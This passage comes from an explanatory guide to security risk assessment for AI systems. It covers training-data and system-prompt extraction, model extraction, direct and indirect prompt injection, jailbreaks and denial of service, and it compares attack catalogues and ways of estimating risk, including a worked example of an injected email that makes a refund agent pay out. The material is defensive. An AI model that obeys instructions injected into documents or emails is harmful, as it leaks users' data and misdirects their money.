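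An attacker can also try to extract information from an AI system. *Membership inference* reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which is damaging if, for example, the data came from patients with a rare disease. Other attacks recover the training text itself. In some tests, certain models output details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although sometimes with the wrong owner. Attackers can extract system prompts too. For certain models and datasets, a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts, so a supplier shouldn't put passwords or client names in them.

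In *model extraction*, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible by this route and that even an equivalent one is very hard to compute in general, but researchers have recovered parts of commercial language models. What an attacker learns can make other attacks easier. The assessor should treat model extraction separately from the extraction of training data, because a defence against one may do nothing for the other. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record, protects the training data but gives no guarantee against copying the model. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from downloading the weights from a badly protected server.

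Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker is the person using the system, such as an employee who tries to get the assistant to show the partners' salaries. A *jailbreak* is a direct attack intended to bypass the restrictions on a model's output, often so that the attacker can use the model for something harmful. Vassilev and colleagues treat this misuse as a fourth attacker goal, separate from violating confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the attacker might not damage the owner's system or data. An assessor who considers only those three properties could leave it out.

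In *indirect* injection, a third party puts the instructions in something the model will read, such as the hidden text in the PDF from the previous section. The victim is usually the user. Researchers have used the method to make systems leak private data, give false summaries and suppress sources. They have also shown how an email could instruct a model to forward the email to everyone in the user's contacts. A single malicious document in a collection can affect answers, which matters to the firm if its software automatically files every client's attachments. The model might not retrieve the document until months after it arrived.

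*Denial of service* stops legitimate users from getting answers. An attacker can flood a model with requests, as with any online service, or send individual inputs that take an unusual amount of computing. An injected instruction can make the model do a long task before it answers, or tell it not to use its search tool. A firm that pays by usage may first notice the attack when its bill rises.

The assessor then has to identify who could carry out each attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between control over the training data, control over the model, control over the documents it reads, and the ability to send it queries. Very few people could change the assistant's weights, but anyone who can email the firm can probably get text to the model, which makes indirect injection one of the most widely available attacks on the list. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, but Vassilev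 and colleagues leave such failures outside their scope.

### Why there is often no patch

A flaw in ordinary software is usually in particular lines of code, so a programmer can rewrite them and customers can install the new version. Many weaknesses in a model can't be traced to particular lines, because the behaviour came out of training together with everything the model does well.

One explanation for evasion, for example, is that models rely on *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that don't match what people see. Training a model on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool, but usually makes it less accurate on normal inputs. Leaks of training data have a similar cause. Feldman, whom Vassilev and colleagues cite, showed that a model must memorise some of its training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

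Prompt injection resembles the more familiar SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. But language models receive instructions and data as one text, and customers buy them to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Suppliers can mark the untrusted parts of the text or train the model to give them less authority, and both may help. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the available defences did not fully protect against every technique.

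Published defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 defences. A theoretical result also shows that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, so training that makes it rarer doesn't remove the vulnerability. Testing is still worthwhile because it can close off many routes and make an attack too much effort for most people.

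This is a problem for methods that start from a list of known flaws. A typical vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with a public catalogue such as CVE, which gives each known flaw a number. The firm's assistant could pass such a scan with every component up to date and still follow an instruction in a PDF. That weakness in the model may have no catalogue number and no patched version to install, so the firm may have no clear point at which to mark it as closed.

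A list of known malicious prompts has a similar problem, since an attacker can always write another. *Robustness* is the system's ability to keep performing as required when inputs or conditions change. How far a test result can support a claim of robustness is a separate question.

It makes more sense to record this kind of weakness as a standing property of the asset. The entry for the firm's model might read, "May follow instructions in documents; last tested in November; assume it can happen." The entry needs a list of events that reopen it, such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a newly published attack, rather than a patch deadline. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output.

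The old lists are still useful. A bug in the software that connects the model to the email account probably has a patch, which the firm should install. An assessor who attributes every problem to the unpredictability of AI will miss some that an engineer could fix quickly.

### Three catalogues of attacks

Since an assessor can't look up individual flaws, the next best source is a catalogue of attack types. The newest is ISO/IEC 27090. According to IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, its main part has one clause each on applying information security, types of compromise, and mitigations, including how mitigations interact with threats and with one another. These interactions matter because a defence against one attack can weaken another part of the system.

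An annex maps the attacks to assets and life cycle stages, which is roughly what an assessor would otherwise have to do by hand. Two more annexes cover *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. The dozen or so threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model stealing, prompt injection, *model inversion* (an attempt to work back from a model to its training data) and output injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related danger, in which software builds a command from a model's answer and runs it without human review.

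IsecT mainly criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation. Its blog post *AI security standard 27090* (ISO27001security) made the same criticism of the final draft. The published scope seems to fit this criticism, since it covers "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems (ISO/IEC), whereas the draft offered guidance on "security threats and failures" (ISO/IEC, 2025).

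For the firm these are serious gaps. The person most likely to look at the wrong client's file is an employee, and a clerk who adds client records to the fine-tuning set by mistake causes the same leak as a thief. But ISO/IEC 27005 already covers both, since its sources of risk include environmental and technical ones as well as human ones, and the human ones can be unintentional. The firm can use 27090 to supplement an assessment based on 27005. To assess harm to outsiders, it needs other documents, including the European draft prEN 18282, which has its own threat categories.

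IsecT also notes how much attention the standard gives to detecting attacks. A firm must detect an attack before it can switch the assistant off, but access rights work even if nobody has noticed the attack. The assessor should look for both kinds of protection, particularly where an attack could stay hidden for months.

The report by Vassilev and colleagues is free and explains more than 27090 appears to, judging by IsecT's account of it. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images, and sort the attacks on each by the attacker's goal. They explain the research behind each attack and say plainly which defences have failed. The report does not cover conventional cyberattacks or accidental flaws, or recommend how much risk to tolerate. It dates from March 2025 and describes research on the security of agents as being at an early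 stage.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the third catalogue, ATLAS. It groups attack *techniques* by *tactic*, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step. Some tactics, such as *Initial Access*, are also common in attacks on conventional computer networks. Two are specific to AI. *AI Model Access* covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as building a substitute model to practise on. Some of this preparation happens on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has little chance of seeing or stopping it.

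An assessment that cites ATLAS should name the release, because ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques as of September 2025, 112 in total. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives a total of about 170 for the May 2026 release, an increase of roughly half. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes monthly and has expanded its coverage of agents and language models.

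| | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | First edition, October 2026 | March 2025 | Monthly releases |
| Arrangement | By type of attack, with a map to assets and life cycle | By type of AI, then by the attacker's goal | By steps in an attack |
| Support for entries | References to research and other guidance | Research literature and some real incidents | Case studies and a label for the strength of evidence |
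| Best use | Checking that an assessment has no obvious hole | Understanding why an attack works and which defences fail | Building and testing realistic scenarios |

The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor guide to its coverage. The malicious PDF would probably fall under one threat in 27090. In ATLAS, the same attack would be a chain of several techniques. The index of Vassilev and colleagues lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and confidentiality. NIST has reported an error on one page of that index, so anyone copying its identifiers should check the correction notice.

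ATLAS's evidence labels are probably its most useful feature for an assessor with a small budget. MITRE marks a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, and uses "demonstrated" and "realized" for stronger evidence. The assessor could start with the realized techniques but shouldn't stop there, because an easy technique can have no reported victims, especially if the victims never noticed the attack.

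### Starting from assets or from events

The firm still can't tell from a catalogue which attacks matter to its own assistant. Since its 2022 edition, ISO/IEC 27005 has contrasted two ways of finding out. In an *asset-based* approach, the assessor lists the assets and looks for the threats and vulnerabilities of each. In an *event-based* approach, the assessor starts with a possible event and works out how it might come about and what would follow. The same edition introduced the *risk scenario*, a sequence or combination of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence.

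Going through the assistant asset by asset, the assessor might find that four people can edit the fine-tuning set and that an old copy is still on a contractor's computer. The assessor might also find that the file store accepts every attachment clients send, and that the assistant's email account gives it access to the whole mailbox, although it needs only one folder. These findings are undramatic, but each concerns a specific problem that somebody can fix this week.

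Now suppose a partner names an event instead, that a client's tax refund goes to a stranger's bank account. Working backwards, we find that the tax return had the wrong account number. The employee who approved it had checked the figures but not the bank details. The assistant had copied the number from a forged letter that appeared to come from the client.

Someone working from the asset list could easily miss this weakness, which is in how the people and the software rely on each other. The file store kept the letter safely, the model read it correctly, and a named employee approved the filing, as the firm's own limit requires. A catalogue of attacks on AI might not help either, since an ordinary forged letter would be enough and there might be no prompt injection.

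The event-based approach has the opposite weakness, because it misses events that nobody thinks of. The partners would probably never think of the contractor's old copy. ISO/IEC's definition of an event gives them one useful prompt, since it includes something expected that doesn't happen. For example, an assistant that omits a filing deadline could harm a client as much as one that leaks a record.

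Real incidents can supply events that assessors would not have thought of. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. It mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. Working through whole scenarios is useful because a control at a step that several attacks share may block all of them.

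The firm could reasonably start by spending an hour with the partners to identify events and a day with the supplier's engineers to identify assets. Any event that doesn't touch a listed asset suggests that the asset list is incomplete. If an asset appears in no event, somebody should ask what would happen if it leaked, changed or disappeared.

### From a weakness to a control objective

The assessor can now pair each threat with the vulnerability it would exploit and write a control objective for each pair. The five-minute figure below is an example.

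| Threat | Vulnerability | Control objective |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends a document containing instructions for the assistant | The model receives data and instructions as one text | Nothing written in a document can make the assistant open another client's files or send anything out of the firm |
| Somebody puts altered examples into the fine-tuning set | The supplier trains on files without checking their origin or later changes | Every training file has a known source, and nobody can change it unnoticed after approval |
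| Somebody sends a document that takes an extreme amount of computing | The assistant has no limit on the work it does for one request | No single document can delay other people's work by more than five minutes |

The firm can meet the first objective in the table with the access rights and approvals it has already set, though doing so does not remove the vulnerability. The objective does not require the assistant to ignore malicious instructions, because nobody can show that a model will always do so.

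The third pair is closer to ordinary engineering. A time limit on each request removes most of the weakness, and a tester can confirm that it works by sending a very long document. The limit will sometimes cut off a legitimate client who sends a 900-page file, so the firm needs another way to handle such files.

Suppliers can detect some poisoning by keeping cryptographic fingerprints of approved files, which show whether anyone has changed the files since approval. But a fingerprint doesn't show whether a file was accurate when it was approved, so a false example from a trusted source would still get through. The assessor should record this remaining risk, because somebody will later have to accept it or pay for more checks.

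The assessment also needs to check the controls behind each objective, because in ISO/IEC 27005 a vulnerability can be a weakness of a control as well as of an asset. Suppose the firm buys a filter that reads incoming documents and blocks suspicious instructions. The filter may well be another language model, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. If the filter were the only control behind the first objective, an input that defeats the model might also get past the filter, and no other control would be there to stop it.

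The forged letter also leads to an objective, though nobody would derive it from an AI catalogue. An employee must phone the client on a number the firm already had before anyone changes the client's bank details.

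## How are the likelihood and the cost of an attack estimated?

The assessor now has a list of attack scenarios, each with a control objective, but probably not enough money to meet every objective this year. To choose between them, the assessor needs a level of risk for each scenario. ISO/IEC 27005 has separate clauses on consequences, likelihood and level of risk. The assessor can express all three in words, points or money, but an attack near the top of the list under one method can be near the bottom under another.

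### Risk matrices

The most familiar method uses a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of loss on the other. The assessor reads each scenario's rating from the matching cell. Quinn and colleagues describe a bank whose experts think that an attack on its mobile app is highly likely and would badly damage customers' trust. The bank rates both likelihood and impact as high, looks up that combination in a NIST table, and records a high exposure.

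Here is a matrix that an online shop might use. All the figures for this shop are invented.

| Chance in a year | Loss under €10,000 | Loss of €10,000 to €100,000 | Loss over €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

It looks sensible, but these are the ratings it gives to four risks:

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss | Rating |
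|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 45% | €90,000 | €40,500 | Medium |
| Leak of customer data | 11% | €110,000 | €12,100 | High |
| Chatbot failure during a sale | 55% | €12,000 | €6,600 | High |
| Defaced product pages | 12% | €11,000 | €1,320 | Medium |

Refund fraud is by far the largest risk, yet it ranks below the data leak and the chatbot failure. It also has the same rating as the defaced pages, a risk about thirty times smaller.

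*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) explains such results mathematically. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its users would do better by choosing at random. The first three risks in the table follow this pattern. The matrix wrongly rates refund fraud below each of the other two, whereas choosing at random would get half of such comparisons right on average. Many security risks probably follow the same pattern, since minor attacks are frequent and disastrous ones are rare.

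According to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), Cox showed that a matrix's colours agree with an underlying numerical ranking only if the designer builds the matrix by certain rules. ISO/IEC 27005 also cautions about symmetrical matrices, in which swapping the likelihood and the consequence leaves the rating unchanged. The shop's matrix is symmetrical, and it rates both a 60% chance of losing €8,000 and a 5% chance of losing €2 million as medium, although the shop could pay for the first loss out of petty cash and the second might put it out of business.

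The inputs are also a problem because, as Cox points out, nobody can objectively put an uncertain loss into one severity band. If a fraud might cost €5,000 or €95,000, two assessors can follow the same instructions and rate it differently, one as low and the other as medium.

Some organisations try to make a matrix more precise by replacing the words with points and multiplying them, so that a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 give a score of 12. PECB, a training body, reports that the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 added a *semi-quantitative* technique of this general kind to the qualitative and quantitative ones. The points are usually *ordinal*, meaning that they show order but not distance. An attack with a likelihood of 4 is more likely than one with a 2, but not necessarily twice as likely, so the score of 12 has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021)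 argues for replacing such scales with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions.

### The case for using them anyway

Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that a matrix can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use it. But he says matrices keep a risk workshop on track, produce results quickly and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. In reply to Cox, he thinks the critics' findings mostly hold within the scope of their studies, but compares those studies to laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which don't show how people use the drug.

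Risk matrices can prompt useful discussion in workshops. When the partners of a small firm debate whether an attack is "likely", somebody may mention the contractor's old copy of the training files. But this discussion doesn't correct the flaws in the matrix's arithmetic. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Talbot's reply relies on experience of using them rather than measurements.

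A stronger defence of ratings such as "medium" is that the firm may have no data. Quinn and colleagues quote IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, which says that quantitative methods generally need high-quality data to give meaningful results. A firm that has used an AI assistant for three months can't look up how often attackers hijack one. If it writes "7.3% a year" in its risk register, the precision is made up, and readers may trust the figure more than they would trust "medium".

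IEC 31010 adds, though, that the rigour of a quantitative method can improve understanding even when the result is uncertain. I think this is the better argument, because the firm can use such a method without reporting a figure as precise as 7.3%.

A firm can write a likelihood as "between 2% and 20%", which takes no more data than "medium" and shows how uncertain the estimate is. A sensible compromise is to use a risk matrix to set aside trivial risks, and to estimate in money any risk that is close to a limit or that somebody wants to spend money on reducing.

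### Estimating in money

The basic formula is short:

**Expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × mean loss per success**

Quinn and colleagues call the cost of one occurrence the *single loss expectancy* and the yearly total the *annualized loss expectancy*. The yearly figure matters because a moderate loss every week can add up to more than a rare disaster. In one of their examples, a hospital puts the chance that a criminal group will target its records at 70%, and the chance that such an attack would succeed at 30%. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance of a successful attack. Such an attack would cost about $1.3 million if it destroyed the data, or $2.5 million if it exposed them, so the expected loss is between $273,000 and $525,000.

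These figures leave out lawsuits and patients who go elsewhere. Quinn and colleagues call such later effects *secondary* impacts and warn that they may exceed the *primary* ones, such as the cost of the investigation. Secondary impacts can also take a long time to appear. Some intruders improve the health of a victim's systems to keep them available for later crimes.

When an expert doesn't know how much an attack would cost, the loss can be estimated from their best case, most likely case and worst case. This is called a *three-point estimate*. For a phishing attack, Quinn and colleagues use $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000. The simple average is $55,000, which is the mean of a *triangular distribution*, a curve that rises in a straight line from the best case to the most likely case and falls in a straight line to the worst. An estimator who trusts the middle figure more can count it four times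 and divide the total by six, which gives $52,500.

To show the uncertainty, they divide the difference between the worst and best cases by six, which gives a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $7,500. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should fall between $45,000 and $60,000. The NIST report gives $39,000 to $66,000, which would need a standard deviation of $13,500, so anyone who copies the example should redo the calculation. A bell curve is also a doubtful choice here because it is symmetrical, while the expert's worst case is twice as far from the middle estimate as the best case.

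An *event tree* breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a probability of success or failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching its end. In the NIST example, malicious code has to pass several defences before it can send data out. The chance that it passes them all is 14.63%, and the loss would be $1.4 million. Multiplying the two gives an exposure of about $205,000. The tree is useful even when the probabilities are rough, because people can argue about one step at a time.

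*Monte Carlo simulation* estimates losses when several figures are uncertain. A computer picks a random value for each figure from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this perhaps several hundred thousand times. The results show how often each size of loss occurs. This avoids the mistake, easily made by hand, of holding one uncertain figure fixed and getting too narrow a range. For example, Quinn and colleagues describe a payroll system with a 50% to 70% chance of attack and a loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million. They suggest that the exposure could be recorded as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but that range holds the chance at 60%. If the chance varies too, the range is $0.85 million to $1.68 million.

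No amount of simulation improves a bad guess, so the people who guess need practice. In April 2025 the FAIR Institute, in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025), asked NIST to add four habits to its draft, and the final text includes all of them:

- Small groups challenge one another's assumptions in estimation workshops.
- Estimators train themselves to judge their own uncertainty, for instance by asking whether they would bet $100 that the answer lies in their range.
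- Analysts find out which uncertain input changes the result most.
- The organisation compares old forecasts with what happened.

The institute promotes its own quantitative method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, so it is not neutral. Even so, the last habit is hard to object to, and the institute says it is rare in cybersecurity. In its letter, the institute also asked NIST to stop implying that semi-quantitative scores are quantitative, and to build scenarios around loss events instead of vague conditions such as "AI risk".

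### A support agent that can pay refunds

Suppose the online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. An attacker hides instructions in an email to make the agent issue refunds that nobody is owed. The shop limits its expected loss to €25,000 a year and its loss from any one event to €50,000. As before, all figures are invented.

The shop expects 40 injection attempts a year. In its event tree, half of the emails get past the ordinary mail filter, the model follows the hidden instructions in one in five of those, and the payment software accepts half of the resulting refunds. Multiplying 50%, 20% and 50% gives each attempt a 5% chance of success, or two successful attacks a year.

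The shop's experts estimate the loss at €5,000 in the best case, €20,000 in the most likely case and €95,000 in the worst case. The worst case is that high because the agent might go on paying for a whole weekend before anyone notices. The mean of a triangular distribution with these values is €40,000, twice the most likely figure, so an assessor who used only the most likely loss would underestimate the risk by half. The expected annual loss is 40 × 5% × €40,000, or €80,000.

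| Case | Chance of success | Mean loss | Expected annual loss | Worst single loss | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 5% | €40,000 | €80,000 | €95,000 | No |
| Filter that halves success | 2.5% | €40,000 | €40,000 | €95,000 | No |
| Refund cap with human approval | 5% | €4,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 | Yes |
| Same cap, after attackers adapt | 50% | €4,000 | €80,000 | €10,000 | No |

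The filter halves the expected loss from malicious emails to €40,000 a year, but an attack that gets through costs as much as before. About 30% of successful attacks would still cost more than the €50,000 limit.

The cap lowers the cost of an attack. The agent can pay small refunds up to a set total, and an employee has to approve anything beyond it. The three loss estimates fall to €500, €1,500 and €10,000, with a mean of €4,000. The agent is as easy to fool as before, but the expected loss is now €8,000 and the shop is within both limits.

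An attacker then finds a wording that the model nearly always obeys, and half of all attempts succeed. The capped system now loses €80,000 a year, the same amount the shop expected to lose with no new control. It still meets the limit for a single event, so a manager who watched only that limit would see nothing wrong.

It helps to work out how wrong an estimate can be before the decision changes. With the cap in place and 40 attempts, the shop exceeds its annual limit once the success rate passes about 16%. If the success rate stays at 5%, exceeding the limit takes 125 attempts. Sending the additional 85 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so the shop should count attempts at least as carefully as it tests the model.

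An expected loss is also only an average. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the shop without new controls would lose nothing in about 13% of years and more than €25,000 in about 80% of them. With the cap, it would lose more than €25,000 in fewer than 2% of years.

Independence is an optimistic assumption for an AI system, because a trick that works on the model once will probably work again until somebody notices. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the year's trick works every time and a 95% chance that it never works. The expected annual loss with the cap is still €8,000, but on average one year in twenty costs €160,000 and the other nineteen cost nothing. The formula gives the same result with or without independence, so the shop needs to look at the bad year separately.

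### FRAME: ranking attacks on a model

Researchers have developed scoring methods for AI that are meant to reduce some of this guesswork. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) covers attacks on machine learning such as evasion, poisoning and model extraction. The owner of a system picks a type of attacker and fills in a questionnaire about what that attacker could access and how bad each kind of failure would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner needs no expertise in attacks on AI.

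The software then calculates a score from 0 to 10 for each attack:

**Risk score = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10**

Feasibility depends on the conditions an attack needs, such as access to the training data. The software multiplies the scores for these conditions, so an attack that needs something impossible scores zero. It calculates feasibility separately for the digital and physical versions of an attack and then combines the results.

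The success rates come from attack records that Shapira and colleagues had a language model extract from papers published since 2010. They checked 50 random records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. When no record matches the owner's system exactly, the software uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the owner of a text-based agent will often depend on less similar records. Laboratory success rates may also be poor predictors of how often a fraudster succeeds against a working shop.

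The method was tried on six real systems, including an email malware classifier and a model that ranks product reviews. The systems' developers said whether they agreed with the top five threats, and three specialists rated the results, giving an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. That is encouraging, but the specialists saw the software's ranking before they judged it, which makes agreement easier. Nobody compared the method's scores with later attacks.

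For the review-ranking model, the top threat, with a score of 5.984, was an attacker who keeps submitting reworded reviews until one ranks higher. Attacks that slow the system down scored below 3, and the owners agreed that these mattered less because somebody would soon notice them. Some scores are listed against different attacks in the paper's chart than in its text, but the owners' comments fit the text.

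The printed formula for impact gives a lower result for a more severe failure, the opposite of what the text describes, so it probably lacks a "1 minus" at the front. A larger problem in the demonstration of a defence makes the defence look better than it is. When retraining cuts an attack's success rate to 30%, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score of 6.0 by 0.3 and get 1.8, but the old score already includes the old success rate. If that rate was 60%, halving it should halve the score to 3.0.

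The scores also have no unit. The software rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on the list gets the top value, even if every attack is difficult. An owner can reasonably use the ranking to decide what to test first, but can't compare a score of 6 with a limit of €25,000 a year.

### CORTEX: sorting weaknesses into tiers

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) start from incidents instead of laboratory attacks. They report sorting more than 1,200 entries, mainly from the public AI Incident Database, into 29 groups of weaknesses. Their counts for these groups add up to only 624, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

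Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact on a similar scale. A curve turns the product of the two into a severity between 0 and 1, which makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five *modifiers*, which cover the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, public access and the risk left after safeguards. The total puts the weakness in one of five tiers, from minimal to critical.

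For a general-purpose public chatbot, prompt injection and training data poisoning both score 0.756, which is "high". Discriminatory outcomes score highest, at 0.770. Two groups with a likelihood of zero have the lowest score, 0.438, because the modifiers alone add up to that much. With these settings, every possible score lies between 0.438 and 0.770, so no score can reach the critical tier, which starts at 0.85, or the minimal tier, which ends at 0.30.

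Muhammad and colleagues' curve gives the worst risks similar severity scores, although they say it amplifies the most serious combinations of likelihood and impact. Raising the product of the two from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to the severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.041.

A Monte Carlo simulation drew 1,000 samples for each of ten groups. For prompt injection, 90% of the results were below 0.771, barely above the original score. This is weak evidence that the score is stable, because the simulation varied likelihood and impact by only 10% either way and the modifiers by a few hundredths. Real changes can be much larger, as in the refund example, where the success rate rose tenfold.

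The shop's refund cap removes 90% of the expected loss but barely changes the CORTEX score for prompt injection. In CORTEX, good safeguards can lower the residual risk modifier from 0.60 to 0.40, the bottom of its default range. That modifier has a weight of 15%, so the score falls only from 0.756 to 0.726 and stays in the high tier. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is a narrow way to represent controls, and that incident databases are affected by underreporting and regional bias. Their 29 groups make a useful checklist, but I would not use the tier to decide whether a control is worth buying.

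### Can experts supply the numbers?

For new kinds of attack, the inputs to a formula in money mostly come from people's judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) offers some evidence on how well that works. The study is about criminals who use AI, not attacks on AI systems, but its formula is close to the shop's. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

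The researchers built nine models of attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For one of them, ransomware against smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how each figure in the model would change as AI became able to solve harder hacking tasks. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again. Each expert gave about 50 estimates per round, and the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers got estimates from a language model playing five different experts.

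The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while losses have no upper limit. Some experts gave wide ranges when they were far from the group's view, as they should, but others hardly did so. One gave a figure one third of the starting value, apparently without considering that value.

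The simulated experts showed the same split between probabilities and quantities. On the ransomware model, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify points of disagreement. They explain that better data are hard to get because attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never detect them.

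For the shop, this suggests putting the most effort into estimating attempts and losses, where experts are least reliable. The refund cap already makes losses easier to estimate, because the shop sets the largest payout itself. The number of attempts will stay uncertain, because the shop can use its logs to count only the malicious emails that a person or program recognised.

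## Where does robustness fit in a security risk assessment?

The shop's estimate for its refund agent was based on the model following one in five hidden instructions, but that figure was invented. A real shop would want to measure it, and a robustness test is the obvious way. The assessor first has to decide where the result belongs, because robustness can enter an assessment in more than one place.

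### Objective, weakness and evidence

Suppose the accountancy firm uses a model to spot forged expense receipts. The partners want it to keep catching forgeries when a photograph is dark or creased, or when somebody has doctored the image. Robustness is then an objective the firm wants to protect, like the confidentiality of its records. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* treats robustness this way, listing it among AI-related objectives as a separate entry from safety and security.

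If the model misses forgeries in dim photographs, its lack of robustness is a vulnerability. How much that matters depends on who could exploit it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The epidemiologist's model may be just as fragile, but few people have a reason or a way to attack it.

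The firm then photographs 300 forged receipts in poor light, and the model misses 12 of them, or 4%. This miss rate is evidence about likelihood, and it belongs in the analysis step with the estimate of how many people will try to submit forged receipts.

Mixing up these roles leads to mistakes. A risk register with separate entries for "poor robustness" and "fraudster gets a forged receipt past the model" counts the same weakness twice. If the firm adopts "96% robust" as its objective only after seeing that test result, the model can't fail.

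A usable objective must specify what has to stay stable and under which changes. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A children's video filter should rarely let a harmful film through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for shoplifters may accept false alarms if it catches most thieves. The firm's objective could be for the model to catch at least 95% of forged receipts in any photograph taken with an ordinary phone. This objective doesn't cover doctored images, which need a separate limit.

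### Article 15 and the misread road sign

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, broadly those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how a system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret this as a division between unintended and deliberate causes. Researchers use "robustness" for both, calling resistance to deliberate manipulation *adversarial robustness* and resistance to things like noise and bad weather *natural robustness*.

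Consider a camera in a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. If snow covers half the sign, the failure falls under paragraph 4. If somebody who wants to cause a crash has put stickers on the sign, it falls under paragraph 5. Now suppose a teenager puts the same stickers in the same place to advertise a band. Nobody has tried to interfere with the car, so the failure goes back to paragraph 4, although the camera receives the same image. (EU law regulates cars mainly through separate approval rules, so this case illustrates the distinction and would not itself be an Article 15 dispute.)

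The assessor can record one vulnerability with two scenarios, snow and an attack. In both, the car doesn't stop, but estimating each likelihood takes different evidence. A manufacturer can estimate how often snow causes a misreading by driving a million kilometres and counting the misreadings. Driving can't show how often an attack would succeed, whatever the distance, because the attacker chooses the sign and the pattern, and can also wait for snow.

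The controls also differ. Adding snowy pictures to the training data helps with weather but may do nothing about stickers. Checking the camera's reading against a map of known signs helps with both. After a crash, investigators may have only the camera's log, which doesn't show whether anyone caused the error on purpose, so a control that works in both cases is worth paying extra for.

The two paragraphs also set different levels of duty. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but "resilient" against attacks. Taken literally, the law is stricter about attacks, although nobody knows how to guarantee resilience against them. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level for both, so a regulator would probably not demand perfection, but the wording gives a manufacturer little help in deciding how much resilience is enough.

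Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act. That law defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm a system or its users. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so snow on a sign could arguably count. A company that follows both laws should therefore state which meaning of "cybersecurity" its assessment uses.

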